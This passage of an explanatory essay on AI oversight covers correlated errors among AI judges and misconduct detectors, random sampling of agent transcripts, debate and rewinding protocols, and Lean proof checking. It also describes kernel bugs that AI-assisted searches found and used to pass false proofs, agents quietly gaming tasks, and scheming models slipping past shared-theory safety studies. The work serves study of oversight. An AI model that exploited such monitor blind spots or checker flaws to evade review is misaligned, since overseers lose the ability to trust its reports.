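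Shared false alarms are even more harmful than shared misses. If the detectors' errors are independent, both flag 64 bad transcripts and about 25 acceptable ones, so a double flag is right 72% of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.5 in both groups, both flag 72 bad transcripts and about 260 acceptable ones. A double flag is then right only 22% of the time, not much better than the 14% for a single flag. Goldman's guru and followers are the extreme case, in which agreement adds no evidence.

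Tools can make the same errors without copying each other. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, give two reasons from medical testing. Tests for the same substance all depend on how much of it is in the sample, and severe cases tend to trigger every test while mild ones are missed. The same is probably true of detectors that read transcripts. Most would catch an agent that announces its plan to cheat, and many would miss one that changes a single number in a configuration file.

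### Inferring error rates from agreement alone

If a reviewer could assume conditional independence, they could learn a lot without knowing any correct answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the error rates of several observers from their verdicts alone, and S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter worked out in 1980 the conditions under which such estimates are possible for medical tests. The approach is called latent-class estimation because it treats the truth about each case as a hidden, or latent, category.

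Whether a reviewer can estimate the detectors' error rates without knowing the right answers depends partly on having at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns. With two detectors, each transcript shows one of four patterns: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 100%, so the reviewer has three independent frequencies but five unknowns: the base rate, two detection rates and two false-positive rates. Many different combinations of rates would fit the data equally well.

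With three detectors, the reviewer has eight patterns and therefore seven independent frequencies. The number of unknowns also rises to seven, so the reviewer can solve for all of them.

Alternatively, the reviewer can run two detectors on two sets of transcripts with different base rates, such as coding tasks and customer-service tasks. If each detector has the same error rates in both sets, this gives six frequencies and six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's general rule that *R* tests require at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations. According to Lewis and Torgerson, the method can perform very poorly when the populations have similar base rates.

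Covariance makes it clearer how agreement can reveal accuracy. The covariance of two detectors' flags is the share of transcripts that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their flags were unrelated. Let *J* be a detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags bad and acceptable transcripts equally often. Under conditional independence, for detectors *i* and *j*,

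cov(*i*, *j*) = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*ᵢ*J*ⱼ

This follows because detectors *i* and *j* both flag a share *pd*ᵢ*d*ⱼ + (1 − *p*)*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ of the transcripts, and subtracting the product of their separate flag rates leaves the expression on the right. Two detectors agree more often than chance would produce only to the extent that both can tell bad transcripts from acceptable ones.

Three detectors give three covariances. Multiplying cov(1, 2) by cov(1, 3) and dividing by cov(2, 3) cancels the other two detectors' terms and leaves *p*(1 − *p*)*J*₁². The same method works for detectors 2 and 3. To find *p*, the reviewer divides the three-way counterpart of the covariance by the square root of the product of the three covariances, which gives (1 − 2*p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Each detector's detection and false-positive rates then follow from how often it flags anything. Swapping the labels "bad" and "acceptable"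 fits the data just as well, but assuming that the detectors are better than chance resolves this ambiguity.

The trouble is that shared errors also produce agreement. Without conditional independence, the formula becomes

cov(*i*, *j*) = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*ᵢ*J*ⱼ + *p* *s*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *p*)*t*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two detectors' flags among bad transcripts and *t*ᵢⱼ is their covariance among acceptable ones. In the example with errors correlated at 0.5, the two detectors jointly flag about 299 more transcripts than unrelated flags would produce. Only 56 of those reflect their ability to detect misconduct, and the other 243 come from shared errors. The reviewer sees only the total.

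However many transcripts there are, the detectors' flags alone cannot distinguish misconduct from another feature that triggers the detectors. Suppose all 10,000 transcripts are acceptable, but 1% are full of harmless error messages. Three detectors each flag 80% of those and 5% of the rest, independently within each group. The eight possible patterns of flags have exactly the same expected frequencies as they would if that 1% were bad transcripts. Latent-class estimation would therefore give a base rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, but those figures would describe the transcripts full of error messages, since there is no misconduct to detect.

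Adding terms for shared errors doesn't solve this, because each term is another unknown. With three detectors and every possible dependence between them, there are 15 unknowns but only seven frequencies. Pepe and Janes note that with three tests, conditional independence cannot be checked from the data. With four or more, analysts can fit models that allow some dependence, but Pepe and Janes cite earlier work showing that the data typically cannot distinguish one form of dependence from another.

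Testing more populations helps only under further assumptions. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* applied two coronavirus tests to three groups: people with symptoms, people with known exposure, and others. The results gave nine frequencies for seven unknowns. The two extra frequencies were just enough to add one shared-error term for infected people and one for uninfected people, if the tests' error rates were the same in every group.

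Pepe and Janes tested latent-class estimation on a dataset with known answers, which contained three hearing tests on 666 subjects and a reliable measure of who had a hearing impairment. The method estimated that 54% of subjects had an impairment, but the true figure was 42%. It also greatly overstated the tests' accuracy. For one test, its formulas give a detection rate of roughly 76% and a false-positive rate of roughly 13%, when the true figures were 62.5% and 36%. The estimates also implied that anyone who tested positive on at least two of the three tests had at least a 78% chance of being impaired, but classifying all such subjects as impaired mislabeled 42% of the unimpaired subjects.

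The published version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Lewis and Torgerson are more favourable to latent-class models and recommend comparing several assumptions about dependence. But in their own example of 200 subjects and three tests, the estimated base rate nearly doubles, from 18.3% when they assume the tests are independent to 36.2% when they allow two tests to share errors among diseased subjects.

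### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Whether such methods suit AI judges therefore depends on how far the judges share errors. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement overstates how similar they are. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the result by its largest possible value. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

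The researchers then had nine AI judges grade 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once in free text for the judges to mark without seeing the correct answers, and once as multiple choice to measure its real accuracy. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because better models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on multiple choice, by 51% to 41%.

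Goel and colleagues also compared the errors of 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and comparing each only with models from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend. The study is correlational and used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so it doesn't establish how similarly models err when they judge long transcripts.

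Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes for a panel of *k* judges with average correlation φ:

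effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the votes, which did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

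Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs from the same family to 0.39 for pairs from different families. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguous sentence pairs can't fully explain why all nine models sometimes disagree with the human majority. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the models may be right on some of them. But the panel amounted to only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to two on a separate task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best, and Kohli allows that future models may share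 fewer errors. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

When only AI judges' scores are available, agreement between the judges can be mistaken for accuracy. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. But the correlation between the humans' ranking and that of the closest AI judge was only 0.33.

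Disagreement between detectors is safer evidence than agreement. If two detectors give different verdicts on a transcript, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 12% of transcripts, at least one of them is wrong on at least 6% of transcripts, no matter how correlated their errors are. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because both can be wrong about the same transcript.

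*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses disagreement between models to flag likely errors. One model answers a question, and a verifier model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each word. The method treats low probabilities as a sign of error. Gorbett and Jana tested it on pairs drawn from seven fairly small models, and scored it by the chance that a wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a right one, where 0.5 is guesswork. On a broad multiple-choice test, the verifier's probabilities scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The method can also catch errors that the answering model makes with confidence.

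Some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families, which suggests that diversity can help more than Kohli's figures imply. But the method depends on the verifier not making the same error. On a set of trivia questions, one pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in the models' knowledge. An overseer can treat surprise as a reason to investigate, but a lack of surprise is weak grounds for approval.

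### How many right answers a judge can save

Since agreement cannot reveal shared errors, someone has to supply correct answers. The hope is that a few human labels, combined with many easily obtained verdicts from an AI judge, will be as informative as many human labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, without human labels, a judge that is right 84% of the time can still rank models in exactly the reverse order. This can happen when several models answer yes-or-no questions and each gets everything right that the judge gets right, plus some more. Each extra correct answer falls on a question that the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks it as a mistake, and the best model ends up with the lowest score.

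A random sample of human labels can correct the bias in an AI judge's scores. The tester averages the judge's scores over many outputs, then has people label a small random sample that the judge has also scored. The average human score minus the average AI score in that sample estimates the correction needed, and adding it to the judge's overall average gives an estimate that is right on average. This works even if the tester doesn't know why the judge errs.

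The labels still limit how precise the estimate can be. Dorner and colleagues consider scores that are either 1 (correct or acceptable) or 0. Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that truly deserve a 1, let *a* be the share of outputs on which the judge's score matches the truth, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They prove that no unbiased method can make a random set of labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many, however many verdicts the judge provides. They then prove that

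if 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

so the labels can be worth at most twice their number. In other words, if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, it can save at most half the ground-truth labels.

The reviewer's case meets this condition. 99% of the transcripts are acceptable, and the verifier model's verdict is correct on about 95%. Putting its rates into the formula gives ρ² of about 0.10, so its verdicts could make 1,000 human labels as informative as at most about 1,115. High accuracy helps little here, because a tool that never flags anything would be correct on 99% of the transcripts and would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

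The theorem concerns estimating an average, such as the share of bad transcripts, and doesn't show that the verifier model is useless for finding individual bad ones. It also has exceptions, since a judge can save more labels if judging is much easier than doing the task, if the judge is a specialised evaluator with plenty of training data, or if the evaluated model is weak. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a version of the theorem raises the limit on savings from a factor of two to a factor of four. Choosing which outputs to label more cleverly than by uniform random sampling might also help, though in the paper's tests the gain over the same sampling method without a judge rarely exceeded a factor of two.

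In experiments on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot comparisons, the possible saving was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a judge's error rates on one model's outputs may not hold for another's, so reusing a correction can distort a comparison between the two.

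### Adding up evidence that shares an assumption

An overseer deciding whether to release a new model may have to combine whole studies, and shared errors can matter even more there than when combining verdicts on individual transcripts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. It argues that the plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

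In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, the combined conclusion may be far too confident, even if each paper is sound given that theory.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the theory they share is false, and every study would miss the model in that case, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. An eleventh study based on the same theory would not lower that minimum.

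Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. AI agents may share weights, training data and reward signals. Human reviewers share biases. Different pieces of research may rely on the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown.

Checking the papers two at a time would not reveal every link. To see why, suppose you toss two fair coins and record whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out because current models couldn't do it could fail at the same time.

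Bowkis and colleagues argue that if an agent selects a few key papers to leave fewer correlations to consider, the overseer must trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. They also doubt that debate and similar forms of scalable oversight solve the problem. Such methods break a question into parts that a person can judge, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and existing methods provide no way to recombine them.

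### Spending human checks on a random sample

The best reply is to use scarce human attention to read a random sample of transcripts in full, instead of trying to model the correlations. The share that people find to be bad is an unbiased estimate of the true share, no matter how many errors the tools have in common. As with the conference schedule, the overseer has to make the random choice.

Larger samples support stronger conclusions. If a random sample of 300 transcripts contains no bad ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all transcripts are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are bad, they would need a random sample of about 3,000 with no bad ones.

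The reviewer can do better by treating flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Suppose they read all 575 flagged transcripts and a random 300 of the 9,425 unflagged ones. At half an hour each, this takes about 440 hours, instead of 5,000 for all 10,000 transcripts. They find 80 bad transcripts among the flagged ones. Another 20 are unflagged, but there is a roughly even chance that none of them is in the sample. If none is, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the verifier model missed at most about 94, so its detection rate is at least 46%. This bound is cautious, since the true rate is 80%, but it requires no assumptions about the verifier model or its resemblance to the agents.

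The result depends on the people who read the sample. Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and on those tasks a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of what people believe. They suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but non-experts cannot, with the experts' answers as ground truth.

Sampling also requires a population to draw from. A company with 10,000 transcripts can tolerate a few bad ones and learn from them, but a company deciding whether to release one new model has no collection of similar models whose later behaviour it can check. It could have people repeat experiments chosen at random from the ten papers, which would expose fabricated or careless results. But the theory behind all ten papers could be wrong even if every experiment replicated.

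## Proof checkers and other tools whose verdicts can be checked

An overseer can use sampling to estimate how many errors a tool makes, but not to determine whether it is right about a particular claim, which a certificate can settle.

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. A person working by hand would try 22 primes, from 2 to 79, before reaching one that divides it. But if the claimant supplies the factors 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the claim, whether or not the claimant is trustworthy. If they supply 83 and 93 instead, the product is 7,719, so these factors don't support the claim. For numbers with several hundred digits, finding the factors may take months of computing, while multiplying them takes a fraction of a second.

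Certificates protect people from accepting false claims, but people can still miss true ones because an untrusted source can withhold a certificate. If an AI model reports that it found no factors, the report is the user's only evidence that it looked.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof in a journal is a sort of certificate, but readers have to fill in steps the author left out, and they sometimes get them wrong. In a proof assistant, people write statements and proofs in a formal language that allows no gaps, and every step must follow one of a fixed list of rules. For example, given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", a rule allows the conclusion "12 is even". A program can confirm that this step fits the rule without using the meaning of "even".

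In the proof assistant Lean, a program called the kernel checks proofs. A finished proof is one long expression, and the kernel works out which statement it proves and compares that with the theorem the author claims. Lean also includes a large amount of software for writing proofs, which its creator, de Moura, describes as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An AI system can therefore find a proof by trial and error, by luck or by a method that nobody understands. If the kernel is correct, it will reject any invalid proof.

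### Two proofs that nobody could survey

Mathematicians took decades to get used to relying on computers in this way. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring regions may match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in the smallest map that would need five colours. A computer took about 1,200 hours to check the arrangements, and no person could repeat the work by hand.

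The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. After proving many theorems in the ordinary way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the others accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought accepting the computer's part of the four-colour proof was much the same. He concluded that people knew the theorem partly by experiment, as they know facts in physics.

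In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations.

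Both theorems now have formal proofs. Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed one for the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. Hales and more than twenty collaborators finished theirs for Kepler's conjecture in 2014. Neither proof is surveyable in Tymoczko's sense, and anyone who accepts them still relies on a computer. But they now rely on a small kernel that has checked a great deal of other mathematics, instead of on little-tested programs written for one problem. This leaves far less for referees to examine.

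### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

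The proof's code consists of 175,187 files, which no panel of referees could have read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo instead ran a series of checks, which Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. People needed to read only the five theorems at the end of the code, and the definitions they use, to see whether they state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Rubinstein set out these theorems, explained what they mean, and scanned the files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption.

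Four machine checks followed, and all had finished without errors by 21 November, the day after the announcement. The first compiled all the files and showed that Lean accepted them unchanged. The second listed every axiom behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption. The third ran each file through the kernel again, in case any code had recorded a theorem without a proper check. The fourth used nanoda, a kernel that a different programmer wrote in another language, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot reported in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

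Rubinstein ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, an agent from the same company as the system that had found the proof. The verdicts came from the kernels. If Claude had judged the proof instead, errors it shared with that system would have been a serious worry. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

Torres also describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written in the ordinary way and appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. They had to follow the argument to judge it, which nobody had to do for Alpöge's proof.

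### Errors in the kernel

The checks on Alpöge's proof were so thorough partly because Lean's kernel had failed that summer. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious errors in the kernel over many years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. According to a release note dated 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found one such error with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem.

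Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof.

De Moura explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and contained an unrelated mistake that had since been corrected. The proof used an expression that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's mistake.

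On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. Lean's release note that day warned that the error could defeat even comparator, the tool recommended for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The theorem's fame helped, since a false result about an obscure problem might not have attracted such attention.

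In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing whole proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. Other proof assistants follow an older design by Robin Milner, in which only the kernel can create a theorem, so they don't need to keep the proof.

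Two days later de Moura had a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. This shows that the two programs have mostly different faults, but not how often nanoda would help in ordinary use, because Selsam was looking for these errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Agreement between kernels, like agreement between detectors, is weaker evidence when they have a common origin.

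So far the danger has come from people looking for errors rather than from AI systems cheating. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### The compiler and the machine

Even a kernel with no mistakes in its source code can go wrong when it runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture. He showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so that it added a secret password to the program that logs users in. A second alteration made the compiler add both alterations to any new copy of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete both from the source code, and new copies of the compiler would still contain them. Someone who read all the source code, including the compiler's, would find nothing wrong.

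A user of a proof assistant therefore relies on the compiler that built the kernel and on the processor that runs it. Either can cause errors by accident as well as through sabotage. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced wrong answers in his work on prime numbers to a faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor.

Lean's developers have reduced these risks without removing them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. This means that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is free of them. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the check is somewhat circular, but an error in the official kernel would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it.

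Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. For compiler bugs to make both versions accept a wrong proof, two unrelated compilers would need to have the same bug. Con-ron is a practical response to Thompson, though both programs may still run on the same processor.

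Software outside the kernel can also mislead people. The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in how Lean splits up text and used it to make Lean display a tick beside a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel itself was sound, as Trail of Bits explains in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests on a file-compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. A specially made 156-byte file triggered a memory error in the Lean software that the program ran on. The tests also found a fault in the program's archive reader, which the proof didn't cover.

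### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

No kernel can check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Sonny illustrates this in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with tiny Lean files that appear to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them work by changing a definition. These three pass every kernel, including one written independently, because what they actually prove is true. A reader can catch the change only by reading the definitions.

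AI systems make this problem more common because they now often translate the mathematics into Lean as well as proving it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects examples in which the Lean version differs from the original text. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

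If the Lean version of the final theorem is faithful, the theorem is true even if the written argument is wrong. But readers who want to learn from that argument or build on one of its intermediate results can't assume that Lean has checked either. If the translation changed the final theorem, Lean has verified a different claim. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in general. People can still compare one short statement with what they meant, as Rubinstein did, but they would struggle to do so for every definition in a long book.

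Even this modest amount of reading is easy to skip when there are many papers. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. At the time of the post, nobody had systematically checked whether the Lean code in the papers that included it proved what those papers claimed.

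### Claims without a short certificate

Some true claims have no obvious certificate, such as the claim that two networks with the same number of points and connecting lines are different. If they were the same network drawn in two ways, a list matching up their points would prove it, but no such list exists for networks that differ.

Someone who cannot tell the two networks apart can still test an AI model that claims to be able to. The tester secretly picks one network at random, redraws it with its points shuffled, and asks the model which network it came from. If the networks differ, a capable enough model can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the drawing doesn't show which one was picked, so even a model with unlimited computing power will be right only half the time. When the test is repeated 20 times with a new random pick each time, the chance of guessing correctly every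 time is about one in a million.

In an interactive proof, the user gains confidence by asking questions that the model cannot predict, rather than by inspecting a finished document. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 result that a user with modest computing power can check any claim in PSPACE this way, although finding the answer may take exponential time. One such claim is that a logical formula has no solution.

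These results apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a contract drafted by an AI model, where a clause is acceptable only if a competent person would judge it acceptable. Shamir's theorem no longer holds when a computation can consult a human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula.

Debate gets around this by making two models compete. One writes out its reasoning in full, the other points to a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is. The honest debater needs only a little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

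The theory treats the judge's verdict on a single step as correct by definition, so if people are systematically wrong about some kind of step, debate will reproduce their mistake. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human verdicts, and that the whole argument can be put in a form that people could check given enough time. Experiments are needed to show how well actual judges do.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the truth. Even then, the honest model may lose if its opponent's argument is too tangled for it to find the flaw. An overseer who distrusts both models has even less reason to rely on the outcome.

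Guan and colleagues propose that an overseer who controls the computer save an AI model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which can't be done with a person. The model's answer to one question cannot depend on the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In one test, an image classifier stood in for human judgement. A verifier needed about 76 samples from the classifier to check computations that consulted it up to 67 million times.

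The method doesn't require an honest model, but it does require that the result being checked stay the same even if a small share of the individual judgements change. A contract that one clause can ruin would not qualify. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

In the standard theory of interactive proofs, the verifier carries out every check perfectly. People misread tables and lose their place. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each round of checking two bounds. The first, *q*, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the least chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then gets through one round with a probability of at most

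1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check lets the false claim pass. The bounds for successive rounds multiply, so a claim becomes less likely to be false with each check it passes. But each round also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues consider an AI model that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers). The overseer wants to accept a false answer at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. The overseer could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done without mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume the overseer has a 93.8% chance of making no mistakes, so a wrong answer could be accepted 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

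Alternatively, they could use a quick test from 1977 that compares the two sides after multiplying them by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Because the test is much easier to carry out, the example sets *c* slightly above 0.99. A wrong answer then has at most about a 0.504 chance of passing one round and a 0.504⁵, or 3.3%, chance of passing five. A correct answer passes all five at least 91% of the time, allowing for occasional poor replies from the model. Repeating a weak but easy check therefore meets both targets, which a single thorough but harder check does not.

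The comparison depends on these figures, which are assumed rather than measured in people. If redoing the multiplication were half as mentally taxing as the example assumes, it would also meet both targets. Small checks are also not always better. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks in a row to reach the same 5% limit. Over that many checks, the organiser would almost certainly make a mistake and might reject a good schedule.

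An ordinary conversation with a model offers no such bounds. Zhang's team also ran trials in which one AI model questioned another about its answers, without any prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers unchanged, and 67% of its right ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. This may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge to pick out the important questions.

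### Questions with no formal statement

All of these methods need a claim that is definitely true or false, and relevant checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgements. Many of the questions that overseers most want to settle call for such judgements, such as whether a model is honest or a plan is wise.

A developer could replace such a question with a narrower one. They might define honesty as agreement between a model's answers and some pattern in its internal activations, then prove a theorem about that pattern. A kernel could check the theorem, but not whether the pattern represents what the model believes. Similarly, a proof might show that a plan stays within its budget and breaks no rule on a list, but people could still disagree about whether the list was right.

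The narrower theorems are still useful because they leave less to dispute. But someone may mistake proof of a narrow claim for proof of the broad one.

### Correct proofs that people do not understand

Even when a certificate settles exactly the right question, people may still not understand why the answer is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The kernels finished checking the proof on 21 November. The guide's second draft, dated the next day, was 265 pages long and reduced the central step to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proved none of them outright.

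The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because of this gap. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. They worry about the number and quality of such papers, and about talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own results. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

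Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, which are public and list their authors' names. STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but reviewers are supposed to form their own judgments of the papers.

Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author has to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because nobody who submitted it can explain it.

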